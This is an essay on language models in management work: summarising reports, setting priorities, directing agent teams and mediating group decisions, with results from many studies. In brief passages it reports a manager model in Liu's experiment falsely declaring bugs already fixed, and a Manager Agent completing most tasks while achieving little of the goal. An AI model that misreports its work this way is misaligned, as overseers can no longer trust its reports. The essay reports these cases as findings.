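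Lee and colleagues traced much of the damage to missing context. They broke each filing into single facts and had a model sort these into headlines, context and boilerplate. Context meant facts, such as caveats or comparisons with last year, whose removal would change how a reader understood a headline. It made up 25% of the facts in the filings and 9% of those in the summaries. Putting the lost context back into summaries that had changed a decision restored the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in 16 to 19%, so the extra length alone doesn't explain the recovery. The gap was narrower for earnings calls, at 33% against 19 to 27%. These documents are shorter, and their summaries had lost less context.

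This suggests asking for context explicitly. The version of the instructions that did so told the summariser that someone would decide from the bullet points alone, that each number needed the comparison that gave it meaning, and that it should include any caveat that changed the interpretation. Flips fell from 31.5% to 21.2% for filings, but the fall for earnings calls was small enough to be chance.

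In the audit, two different models each write a summary, and an agent searches the original for the points on which they disagree. After at least four such checks, it must pick the summary that overstates less. It may not edit either one, because its edits made the summaries worse in early trials. On a call by the defence company Lockheed Martin, for example, management described the American missile-defence project Golden Dome as an opportunity that it could not yet quantify, and warned that old programmes might still cause losses. One summary called Golden Dome a main source of new upside and dropped the warning, while the other kept both qualifications. The agent chose the second summary, which led to the same neutral decision as the full transcript, while the first led to a prediction of a gain.

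Audited summaries caused the fewest flips in the table, but their lead over summaries written under an instruction to keep the context could be due to chance. Rewriting the instructions gives most of the benefit without extra work on each document.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to managers, because the readers were small language models. A person who knows the business may notice a missing caveat and ask about it. But a person facing eighty pages may skim the original and miss the caveat anyway, so the human rate of changed decisions after rereading could well be higher than 7%. Filings are also unusual documents, written with lawyers in mind and full of qualifications. And a changed decision isn't necessarily a mistake, since the decision based on the full text might be the wrong one.

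Lee and colleagues offer one piece of evidence on that last point. In a commercial product that forecasts share prices, they replaced the original documents with summaries and compared the predicted ranking of companies with their actual returns. Forecasts from audited summaries were 8.3% better than those from the originals and 23.8% better than those from plain summaries, which implies that plain summaries made the forecasts about an eighth worse than the originals did. The test covered only three financial quarters, but the result is encouraging because it means a good summary can serve a reader better than the whole document, at least when the reader is a machine.

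### Whose views a summary includes

Disagreement is also easily lost in a summary. If seven people in an hour-long meeting support a launch date and one engineer thinks it unsafe, the engineer's objection might take up only a minute. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that many summarisers treat frequency as a sign of importance, and so give little weight to views that are rare but may matter.

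*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well language models summarise public opinion. The models summarised the written views of 1,000 Americans on a question such as tariff policy, and a smaller model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, scored how well each view came through on a scale from 0 to 1. The views of people who believed that most Americans disagreed with them scored up to 0.08 lower than everyone else's on tariffs, and about 0.02 lower on an open question about how AI changes life. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07.

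The researchers also identified minority views with software that picked out the opinions least like the others. These scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by 0.002 at most, so group size does not explain the gap. The people who felt alone in their views and the people whose views were unusual were mostly different people, and the summaries served both groups worse. People who felt alone often wrote hesitantly. In a company, a junior employee who begins "I'm not sure, but" may lose out in the same way.

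The order in which people speak can also affect a summary. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 debates of the European Parliament. Another model tried to reconstruct each speaker's argument from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the result with the actual speech. They used this method because standard scores don't measure whether a summary attributes views to the right speakers. In a toy debate, John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste and Ringo would prefer pastries. A summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72 on a common measure of similarity in meaning, higher than the 0.62 for an accurate paraphrase.

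In summaries of plenary debates, two Claude models represented early speakers best. Two small open models favoured the last speakers and left out many in the middle, while GPT-5 showed the least bias by speaking order. Speakers of languages other than English were represented less faithfully, even when the models worked from official English translations. Left-of-centre parties were represented better, mainly because the summaries included more of what their members had said. The result on language matters for firms with offices in several countries, although a plenary debate is very different from a project meeting.

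Cunningham and colleagues reduced the bias over speaking order in all five models by having them summarise in stages. The model first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings (issue, position, argument, proposal), then combined the entries under each heading, and then wrote the overall summary. This did not reduce the gaps between parties and languages. Instructing the model to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference to the bias over speaking order.

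Some instructions do work, if they ask the model to report disagreement. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) compares summaries of historical accounts that contradict each other. Models told to preserve the conflict were better at attributing claims and keeping the dispute visible. If one source gives 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, a summary that reports both figures is more useful than one that averages them, since the average contradicts both sources. Similarly, if sales expects 900 orders and operations can fill 400, an estimate of 650 hides a disagreement that the manager needs to know about.

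### Summaries of summaries

Reports in a large organisation pass upwards through several people, each of whom shortens them. Automating every stage makes this faster but does not reduce the number of stages. Suppose an engineer reports that a new scheduling system passed its tests but that nobody has tried it with a full order book. One model summarises the engineer's report for the department, another summarises the department's reports for the division, and a third writes a page for the chief operating officer. If each summary has a 70% chance of keeping the caveat, the caveat reaches the chief operating officer about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343). If each has a 95% chance of keeping the test result, the result gets there 86% of the time. Assuming the two are independent, the chief operating officer reads that the system passed its tests, without the caveat, in 56% of cases.

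*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) derives the general rule that if each step in a chain of AI agents passes on a signal with reliability γ, the signal after L steps has γ^L times its original strength. A longer chain helps only if the intermediate steps add evidence, for instance by checking a claim against a database. In many hierarchies they also add bias. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) warns that a senior agent, which combines its subordinates' reports into one conclusion, adds its own bias to theirs, and that only its version is passed on.

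*Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019), by Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, measured what is lost when people summarise summaries. Online workers shortened 16 medical journal abstracts from about 2,000 characters to 1,000, then 500, and eventually to 64, with each worker seeing only the previous worker's version. A second group wrote summaries of the same lengths directly from the originals, so the difference between the groups was due to the chain, not the length limit. Summaries from the chains gave the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than those written from the originals. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers seemed more likely to die until the researchers allowed for smoking, which reversed the association. The last summary in its chain contradicted that finding.

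In the 2019 experiment, the risk of losing information also changed from stage to stage, whereas the arithmetic above assumes that a caveat faces the same risk each time. Key phrases that had survived one round of shortening became more likely to survive the next, while facts became less likely to. Summaries that stayed close to the original wording lost less in later rounds. A very good early summary could also help later summarisers. Most kinds of fact then survived about as well as in direct summaries, or better, although the conclusion still suffered.

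Language models also lose and distort information when they repeatedly rewrite a text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate news items into another language and back a hundred times. With Thai as the other language, a story about a lorry driver fined after a load of slabs destroyed a £50,000 car became one about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it. The distortion was slight with French, and stricter instructions reduced it. Companies don't translate their reports a hundred times, so it is more useful to know which details disappear first. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes chains of AI messages in which places, organisations and central figures lasted, while hedges, quotations and qualifications vanished early. When the researchers asked the last model to rewrite the result for a human reader,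 it restored almost none of the lost material.

The remedy is to use fewer stages of summary. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) reports that when agents pass work along in succession, summarising earlier summaries causes most of the loss, and that the loss goes away when each summary draws on the original record. In the scheduling example, a model would write the chief operating officer's page directly from the engineers' reports. One summary of so much material has to leave out more than any single stage did, but even if it kept the caveat only half the time, that would be better than 34%. A language model can do this where a hierarchy of managers can't, because no divisional head has time to read every engineer's report.

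This seems to contradict Cunningham and colleagues, who got better results by adding steps. But their first step summarised each speech from its full text, so the later steps always had material from every speaker. Dividing a document at arbitrary points doesn't have this benefit. In the Lee experiment, joined summaries of separate parts did about as badly as plain summaries on filings and worse on earnings calls. Splitting by person, team or project therefore makes more sense than splitting by page count.

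### Briefings that a manager can check

Every claim in a briefing should link to the paragraph, message or minute of the recording it is based on. The chief operating officer's briefing might read: "The scheduling system passed its tests on 4 March (test report, section 2). It has not yet been tried with a full order book (section 5). Priya wants to delay the launch by a month and the other four do not (meeting of 6 March, minute 31)." Following a link takes seconds, so people may check the claims. The company also has to keep the transcripts and reports for as long as anyone might want to follow the links.

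Links help readers catch invention and exaggeration but not omission, because a missing sentence has no link. Every briefing should therefore include two compulsory lines, one for dissent and one for bad news, such as delays, complaints and failed tests. The dissent line should name the person who disagreed and report what they said. If the model finds nothing for a line, it should say so and list what it searched, so that the reader knows where it looked. A model that must fill a line may present a passing doubt as strong opposition, but the reader can follow the link and hear the tone. The lines will also miss bad news that staff never write down or say in a recorded meeting.

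To spot-check the briefings, someone should pick a few reports at random each month, read them in full, write down the two or three points that a decision would depend on, and only then look at whether the briefing includes them. A checker who starts with the briefing will confirm that its sentences are true, as they all were in the software example, but can miss what it leaves out. Reports from people who write hesitantly or in a second language should be checked more often.

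A company can also test how often briefings change its own managers' decisions. For a sample of past decisions, one manager decides from the briefing and another from the full documents. Two people may disagree even on the same evidence, so a second pair of managers should both decide from the full documents for comparison. If the first pair disagrees on 12 of 40 decisions and the second on 10, the briefings are probably doing little harm. If the second pair disagrees on only 3, the company should check what the briefings left out in the cases where the first pair disagreed.

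Summaries may be enough for a manager to choose which of thirty reports to open. If one of those reports informs an irreversible decision, the time that summaries save on the others is best spent reading that report in full.

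## Setting priorities and assigning work

A manager who knows how the work is going still has to decide what the team does next and who does it. A language model can help with both, since it can read every request, estimate what each is worth and propose a ranking within minutes. The quality of the ranking depends on the company's records and on whether anyone has told the model what the company wants.

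### From requests to a plan

Ranking work by calculation takes six steps, and a model can do part of each from records alone.

| Step | What a model can do from records | What someone has to tell it |
|---|---|---|
| List the candidate work | Collect requests from emails, tickets and meeting notes | Useful work that nobody has requested |
| Estimate value | Compare sales or savings from similar projects | What counts as value, and how to weigh one kind against another |
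| Estimate chance of success and cost | Compare with how earlier projects went | Recent changes that no record mentions |
| Rank | Do the arithmetic | Which work must go ahead whatever its rank |
| Match tasks to people | Compare skills, workloads and calendars | How much speed to give up for fairness or training |
| Revise as results arrive | Update the estimates and rank again | How much disruption the team can stand |

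In an invented example, a software team has three candidate projects. Each project's score is its value in thousands of pounds times its chance of success, divided by the weeks of work.

| Project | Value | Chance | Weeks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: new ordering system | 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| B: faster search | 60 | 0.8 | 4 | 12 |
| C: corrected invoices | 30 | 0.9 | 3 | 9 |

The score is the expected value per week of the team's time. A has a slightly higher expected value than B (50 against 48) but takes a week longer, so B comes first. The formula is only a guide when projects have to fit a fixed period. In eight weeks the team could finish B and C (expected value 75) or A and C (77), but not A and B.

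Now suppose a customer has told the account manager by phone that they will leave if A is delayed, and nobody has written this down. Keeping the customer is worth 40, so A's value rises to 140, its score becomes 14 and it moves to the top. The model's first calculation was correct, so a manager who checked the arithmetic would not have found the omission.

A model can still help to find such facts by working out which ones would change the ranking. A overtakes B if it is worth more than £120,000, if its chance of success is above 60%, or if the team can finish it in just over four weeks. An extra £20,000 of value is enough, so it makes sense to ask everyone who deals with A's customers whether they know of anything the estimate leaves out. A company could have the model send a question like this with every draft ranking.

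When the team revises the plan, it should count only the work that remains. If A runs into trouble after two weeks and its chance of success drops to 30%, its score is 140 × 0.3 / 3, which is still 14. The team should carry on with A because the two weeks already spent have reduced the work left.

### Forecasts and advice

Estimating a project's value and chance of success requires forecasting, and there is good evidence that models can forecast better than managers when both have the same information. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested models on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have read about the outcomes. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of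 870 comparisons, and the researchers used its answers to rank the projects. They also recruited 346 managers and three investors with MBAs.

The researchers then compared each ranking with the money the projects raised. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking, the human evaluators scored between 0.04 and 0.45, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. It put about 79% of pairs of projects in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the strongest human forecaster. Combining the forecasts of several models, or of models and people, did not beat the best model alone. A manager who adjusts a good model's forecast may therefore make it worse.

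The test suited the models in some ways. The managers and models worked from the same written descriptions, whereas a manager who ranks their own team's projects has information that the model lacks. The projects also succeeded by appealing to the public, and models are trained on an enormous amount of what the public writes. Thirty projects is a small sample, although the gap between the best model and the managers was large.

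Most managers who use a model today ask it for advice and make the forecast themselves. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives recent share prices for the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to forecast the price a month later. Half could then question ChatGPT while the other half talked to their peers, and then everyone forecast again. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

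The models' biases may explain part of this. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models overestimate how much recent trends in a share price will continue and give too narrow a range around their forecasts. Still, the executives forecast only one share, which had risen steeply, and whether extra optimism helps or hurts depends on what the price does next. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its forecasts without any advice. The more general concern is that confidence rose although accuracy fell.

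Advice can also help some people and harm others. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues report a five-month experiment with 640 business owners in Kenya, in which a randomly chosen group received an assistant built on GPT-4. They detected no average effect on revenue or profit. The assistant made owners whose businesses were already doing badly do nearly 10% worse, while those doing well may have gained more than 15%. According to Otis and colleagues, stronger and weaker owners seemed to ask similar questions and receive similar advice, but to act on different parts of it. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, they explain that weaker owners followed generic or misleading suggestions because they lacked the judgement to filter them out.

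GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones give better advice, so the losses may be smaller now. But a company that gives every manager the same assistant should check the results of its weaker managers separately, because an average can hide the harm.

### Work with a clear score

Models do best at setting priorities when they can try something, see a score and try again. Research teams work like this when they choose which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models make that choice on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so a model gained nothing from being a better programmer. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one AI chip.

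Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the efficiency of the experts' best attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models on these tasks has doubled about every three months.

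The models are also getting better at predicting an experiment's result before anyone runs it, which is close to estimating a project's chance of success. In a test on 1,173 past experiments, their error was halfway between that of a naive forecast, which repeats the last score, and the minimum that random variation allows.

Language models are weaker at deciding what a result means. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. A manager makes a similar mistake by moving staff to whichever project had a good week. If a model revises a team's priorities, someone should decide how much the estimates must change before it reassigns anyone.

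Assigning people to tasks can have a clear score too. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked models to match up to 50 workers with 50 tasks, without telling them which workers preferred or suited which tasks. After each attempt, the model received a list of a few problems with its assignment. If Ana has the audit and Ben has the website, but Ana would rather do the website and is better at it than Ben, then Ana and the website count as one problem. The score compared the number of problems left after 100 attempts with the average number in a random assignment. If the random average was 200 and the model's assignment had 20, the model scored 90%.

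Scores on the largest version of the test rose by about 50 percentage points a year for models released between May 2024 and November 2025. These models are now old, so the test is mainly useful as a record of how quickly the skill appeared. A company that already has everyone's preferences in a database doesn't need a language model to assign work, because it can use a simple method that the economists David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. A model is more useful for finding those preferences in emails and past reviews.

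### Goals that people dispute

Most managerial priorities have no agreed score. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how models perform without a visible score by hiding it on four of their tasks. The models knew that a score existed but not how the researchers calculated it. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these falls could be due to chance. The comparison was also unfair to the models, since the experts had seen their scores.

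This is weaker evidence against the models than it first appears. They usually coped by guessing what the hidden score would reward and building their own test data from that guess. Both lost roughly half their efficiency, which a leading model would regain in about three months at the recent rate of progress. If a company knows what it wants but measures it badly, better models will probably overcome much of the problem.

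When the goal itself is disputed, there is no hidden score to guess. Suppose the sales director accepts the revised table, with A at the top, but the finance director thinks corrected invoices are worth 60 instead of 30, because wrong ones are damaging the company's reputation. C's score becomes 60 × 0.9 / 3 = 18, and C moves ahead of A. A model can calculate both rankings and show that the disagreement is entirely about the value of reputation. More data about invoices may narrow the gap, but someone with the authority to settle the dispute still has to decide how much the company should care about its reputation compared with this year's sales.

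Feedback is also much poorer in a company than in TasteVal. Scoring in TasteVal typically takes less than ten minutes, while a company may wait a year to learn whether a project paid off. The company never learns how the rejected projects would have gone, so a bad ranking can go unnoticed indefinitely. TasteVal gave every model its research problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn point out that they did not measure the ability to choose which problems are worth solving, which is mostly what a manager does when setting priorities.

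If nobody decides which goal matters more, the model will in effect decide. Fish and colleagues tested this by having a model assign tasks to four invented workers of unequal productivity over 30 rounds. The instructions asked the model to maximise the company's revenue and to minimise differences in pay, without saying which mattered more. Larger tasks paid the worker more, and the company earned most when the most productive workers got the largest tasks. Equal pay reduced revenue by about 30%.

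On a scale from 0 for equal pay to 1 for the highest revenue, GPT-4.1 scored 0.00, GPT-5 scored 0.23 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.69. Nearly all of the 16 models did well when given only one of the two goals, so the differences came mostly from how they weighed the goals rather than from skill. Claude Opus 4.1 weighed them inconsistently, with every run scoring either below 0.4 or above 0.8. A company that changed model suppliers could therefore change its staff's pay without changing its instructions. Newer models may balance the goals differently, but they will still have to balance them. It would be better for the company to state the trade-off itself, for example by accepting up to 10% less revenue to keep pay more equal.

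Models also lean towards certain options in larger strategic choices. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, gave seven leading models seven choices between opposing strategies, such as offering a distinctive product or competing on cost. Each model answered 50 times. On most of the choices, the models leaned the same way, towards options fashionable in business writing, such as distinctive products, long-term thinking and using AI to assist workers instead of replacing them.

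Romasanta and colleagues then ran more than 15,000 trials in which they gave ChatGPT different descriptions of the company, from a technology start-up to a traditional construction firm. The descriptions shifted the share of fashionable answers by only 11% on average, and sometimes in the wrong direction. In other trials, reversing the order of the two options, which has nothing to do with their merits, made the fashionable answer 19% less likely. When ChatGPT did not have to choose, it often recommended both strategies, which avoids the decision the manager asked for help with.

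The simulated companies had no outcomes to check the advice against, so the fashionable answer may have been right for some of them. But the advice did not depend heavily on the company, as good advice should. The models in the Kickstarter tournament did much better, probably because they were forecasting a definite quantity, the money raised. The tournament also presented each pair in both orders, a precaution managers can easily copy. It helps, too, to ask the model for the strongest case for the option it rejected.

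### Directing work that is under way

A plan needs someone to hand out tasks, notice delays and change course. Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, call a system that does all of this a Manager Agent. They tested GPT-5 in the role on 20 simulated projects, including an airline launch, a contract negotiation and a university accreditation. The workers were AI agents and simulated people. Each project ran five times with each of three methods:

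| Method | Goal achieved (0 to 1) | Rules followed (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Took actions at random | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Reasoned before each action | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assigned every task at the start, then left the team alone | 0.502 | 0.475 |

No method was consistently best. Assigning everything at the start achieved more of the goal on average, and was faster than managing step by step in 16 of the 20 projects. It did especially well on projects with many separate actions, such as a marketing campaign. The step-by-step manager followed the rules better, particularly in projects that were mostly paperwork. It was slow, averaging 46.9 hours per project, because work often stopped to wait for a person. It also got 80% of its tasks completed while achieving less than a third of the goal. Rating it by completed tasks would have made it look successful, which can also happen when companies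 rate people by metrics.

Masters and colleagues conclude that a manager's interventions can do harm. GPT-5 is more than a year old and the people were simulated, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But speed, rules and results conflict whichever model is used, and a company has to say which it would give up first. Masters and colleagues also note that an agent that learns from past assignments might keep giving the interesting work to the same group. If a company wants junior staff to learn from difficult tasks, it has to make that a goal too.

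Agents can also direct other agents. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) tested this on 200 real software bugs, with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, managing a weaker and cheaper one, GPT-5-mini. The manager could not open the code. It read the bug description, sent the worker to investigate specific questions, wrote a plan from the answers and reviewed the result.

| Arrangement | Bugs fixed |
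|---|---|
| Strong manager directing a weak worker | 62% |
| Strong model working alone | 60% |
| Weak worker, with a strong model that only reviewed | 53% |
| Weak model working alone | 51% |

The managed pair did about as well as the strong model alone and used about a fifth as much of the strong model's input and output. Most of the gain came from giving directions before the work started, since review alone added only two points. On 50 of the bugs, Liu also paired a weak manager with a weak worker. The pair fixed 21, and the weak model alone fixed 22. A one-bug difference is weak support for Liu's view that a weak manager does harm, because identical set-ups varied by about ten points on small samples, so it is safer to say that a weak manager did not help.

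How the manager gave instructions also mattered. The worker fixed 64% of the 50 bugs when it could use its own judgement on the first attempt and had to follow exact corrections afterwards. It fixed 52% with strict instructions throughout and 54% with none. When Liu let the manager read the code in early trials, the manager tended to declare the bug already fixed. In another early run, the manager ordered 317 investigations of a single bug and crashed the system, so Liu capped investigations at three per round.

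The manager in Liu's study knew only what its worker reported. In one case, the worker succeeded because it noticed a parameter that the plan had left out and no report had mentioned. A model that directs people has the same problem on a larger scale, since experienced staff often know far more about their work than they report. Liu's result suggests that direction helps when the manager is more capable than the worker, and a model that supervises specialists may not be. Such a model should probably set the aim and the deadline and leave the method to the person doing the work.

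### Whether people follow the plan

A ranking has no effect unless people act on it, and staff may have AI advice of their own. *LLMs, Compliance, and Decision-Making in Organizations* (Chen, 2026) describes a registered field experiment on this, scheduled for July to November 2026 at a large shrimp farm in China. An AI system uses weather, water and past records to forecast when to harvest each pond, and managers and workers see the same recommendations. For randomly chosen ponds, workers can also ask a chatbot to explain the recommendation. Chen will measure whether workers follow the manager's instruction to harvest a pond on a given day, especially when the AI recommends something else. The chatbot might help workers see the reasons for an instruction or give them an excuse to ignore it.

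The registry has no results for the trial, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere by early December 2026. Workers have the forecasts for every pond, so the trial can measure the effect of adding a chatbot but not the effect of sharing the forecasts. The registration lists only 12 clusters and 67 observations, so the trial would probably detect only a large effect.

The closest evidence comes from medicine. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that patients with access to an AI chatbot complied less with their doctors and were less satisfied with them. The chatbot often advised against medicines and recommended tests, and these patients' doctors prescribed less and tested more. Patients can ignore a doctor much more easily than employees can ignore a manager, so the effect at work may be smaller.

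Less compliance could also be good for the farm, because a worker who disobeys saves the harvest when the forecast is right and the manager is wrong. But if the worker is wrong, the manager has lost control of a decision they still have to answer for. Before giving staff and managers the same tool, a company should decide whose view prevails when they disagree, and how a worker can object while there is still time to change the decision.

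## Mediating disagreements and group decisions

Sales wants to release a product in May, and engineering wants to wait until July. A manager who steps into this argument has three jobs, which a company can delegate separately:

- stating each side's view in terms that its holders accept
- drafting a position that both sides can live with, such as a May release to ten customers who have agreed to report faults
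- deciding, if no draft satisfies everyone

Language models have done well at drafting. In the largest experiment so far, they stated people's views about as fairly as amateur human mediators did. Researchers have mostly left the decisions to people.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind ran the first large test of a language model as a mediator. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, called their system the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works like a mediator who visits each party in a separate room, since people write to the system in private and never argue with each other. In all, 5,734 adults in the UK took part. One question takes a group of about five people 15 minutes:

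1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes many candidate statements on behalf of the whole group.
3. A second model, trained on the rankings of earlier participants, predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the candidates that come out on top.
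5. The participants rank these themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each person privately criticises the winner.
7. The system writes and selects revised statements in the light of the criticisms, and the group ranks those too.
8. Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator, who received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine wrote longer statements, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. However, the human mediators were amateurs and the comparison omitted the round of criticism, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional.

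A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine was therefore better at drafting statements people would accept, without being detectably better at representing their views.

Between 64% and 68% of participants preferred the statement revised in response to criticism, and it also did better than a second attempt by a system that hadn't read the criticisms. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, equal to their share of the group, and the revised ones gave them 0.36. Summaries often lose minority views, so this is a good reason to let people respond to a draft before anyone acts on it.

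Participants also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group that splits three to two scores 20 and a group that splits four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, as if one in five groups had gone from three-to-two to four-to-one. In one set of groups, the share in unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. The majority grew in about 30% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

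Groups converged by a similar amount when a human mediator wrote the statement they preferred. A manager could therefore get much of the benefit without software by collecting opinions in private, drafting a statement and inviting criticism of it. The machine's advantage is that it writes a draft in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

### Choosing among drafts

The voting rule can determine the result. Suppose five colleagues must agree when to move customers to a new billing system. Draft A moves everyone before Christmas, draft B moves half now and half in the spring, and draft C moves everyone in the spring. Two colleagues rank the drafts A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C.

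| Voting rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Count first choices | A and C tie with two votes each, and B has one |
| Drop the draft with the fewest first choices, then recount | A beats C by 3 to 2 |
| Compare the drafts two at a time | B beats A by 3 to 2 and C by 3 to 2 |

Only one person put B first, yet it beats each of its rivals in pairwise comparisons. A system that writes its own drafts must also handle near-duplicates. If the model writes two versions of A and A's supporters split between them, C has the most first choices, although three of the five people like it least. Tessler and colleagues chose a rule whose result near-duplicates cannot change in this way. Both the Schulze method, which builds on pairwise comparisons, and dropping and recounting have this property, but the Schulze method would choose B and dropping and recounting would choose A. *Habermolt* (2026), a later system,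 uses the Schulze method. Its AI representatives write and rank drafts so that people need not keep returning to the discussion.

The case for compromise is that nobody gets their last choice with B, while two people do with A. But B also means that four of the five give up the draft they wanted, and the support staff, who had no vote, must run two billing systems all winter. Rankings also don't show how much people care. Suppose A's supporters would score A at 10 out of 10, B at 1 and C at 0. C's supporters would score C at 10, B at 3 and A at 0, and the fifth colleague would score B at 10, A at 9 and C at 0. The rankings are unchanged, but A totals 29, C 20 and B 18. Voting by scores wouldn't solve the problem, because people could exaggerate. It is more useful to ask everyone what they could not accept and why.

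Whoever writes the drafts also has power over the outcome, because a group can't choose a statement that was never drafted. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers people's preferences instead of asking for them, and that participants then rank only the top four statements. A wrong prediction about one person could remove a good compromise before anybody sees it. Letting people add their own drafts is an easy safeguard.

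Some critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may work against deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. It also reports Palomo Hernández's point that the target, the training data and the voting rule each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. The billing example supports this, since two reasonable rules lead to different drafts. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they differ.

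That sort of statement is often more useful to a manager, because it shows what the decision is about. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up to the original paper, suggests that a system could report where a group agrees and where it disagrees, and leave the disagreement to a vote or a negotiation. In the billing case, it might report that all five want the old system gone by summer and disagree only about whether to risk a fault during the Christmas peak.

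### Facilitators in meetings

A meeting can also fail because members don't share what they know. Psychologists study this with the hidden profile task, in which each member of a group has different facts and the best option is clear only when they combine them. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave such a task to 281 groups of five, who had ten minutes in a text chat to choose a city for a sporting event. The best city had a score of 6 (good facts minus bad ones) and the next best had 2, but the researchers distributed the facts so that each member, seeing only their own, would favour the second-best city.

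Some groups had GPT-4o as a facilitator, which wrote to them every 90 seconds, drew in quiet members and kept a tally of pros and cons. All five members contributed a new fact in 61% of these groups, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator and 47% of groups with a human one. The AI-assisted groups did not make better decisions, choosing the best city 23% of the time compared with 31% for unassisted groups, a difference small enough to be chance. In 63% of the AI-assisted groups, members mentioned enough facts to put the best city ahead, but most of these groups still went with their first impression.

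A newer experiment had a better result. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates. After new messages, GPT-5 rated from 0 to 100 how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against an emerging favourite. It took the highest-rated action if the rating exceeded 70 and otherwise did not intervene. It had no information about the candidates. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of groups with the facilitator and 32.6% without it.

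Better timing, the counter-arguments and a stronger model may all have contributed, but the task was also easier in one respect. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so no group started out united behind the wrong one. A group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to reach unanimity. Part of the gain may therefore come from more agreement rather than better judgement. Córdova and colleagues also note that their groups were strangers who met once, by text.

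The facilitator worked equally well whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately, but participants preferred the shared version on seven of eight measures. One participant with a private facilitator disliked that it "had different responses for every group member". This suggests using one facilitator whose messages everyone can see.

### When one person in the room is the boss

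Unlike citizens discussing the voting age, who have equal votes and will probably never meet again, colleagues have unequal power and must keep working together. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee and Lee (2026) set up 24 groups in South Korea, each with three people in senior roles and one junior who held a minority view. In some groups, an AI system posted its own arguments against the seniors' preference. In others, it also took private messages from the junior, reworded them and posted them as its own.

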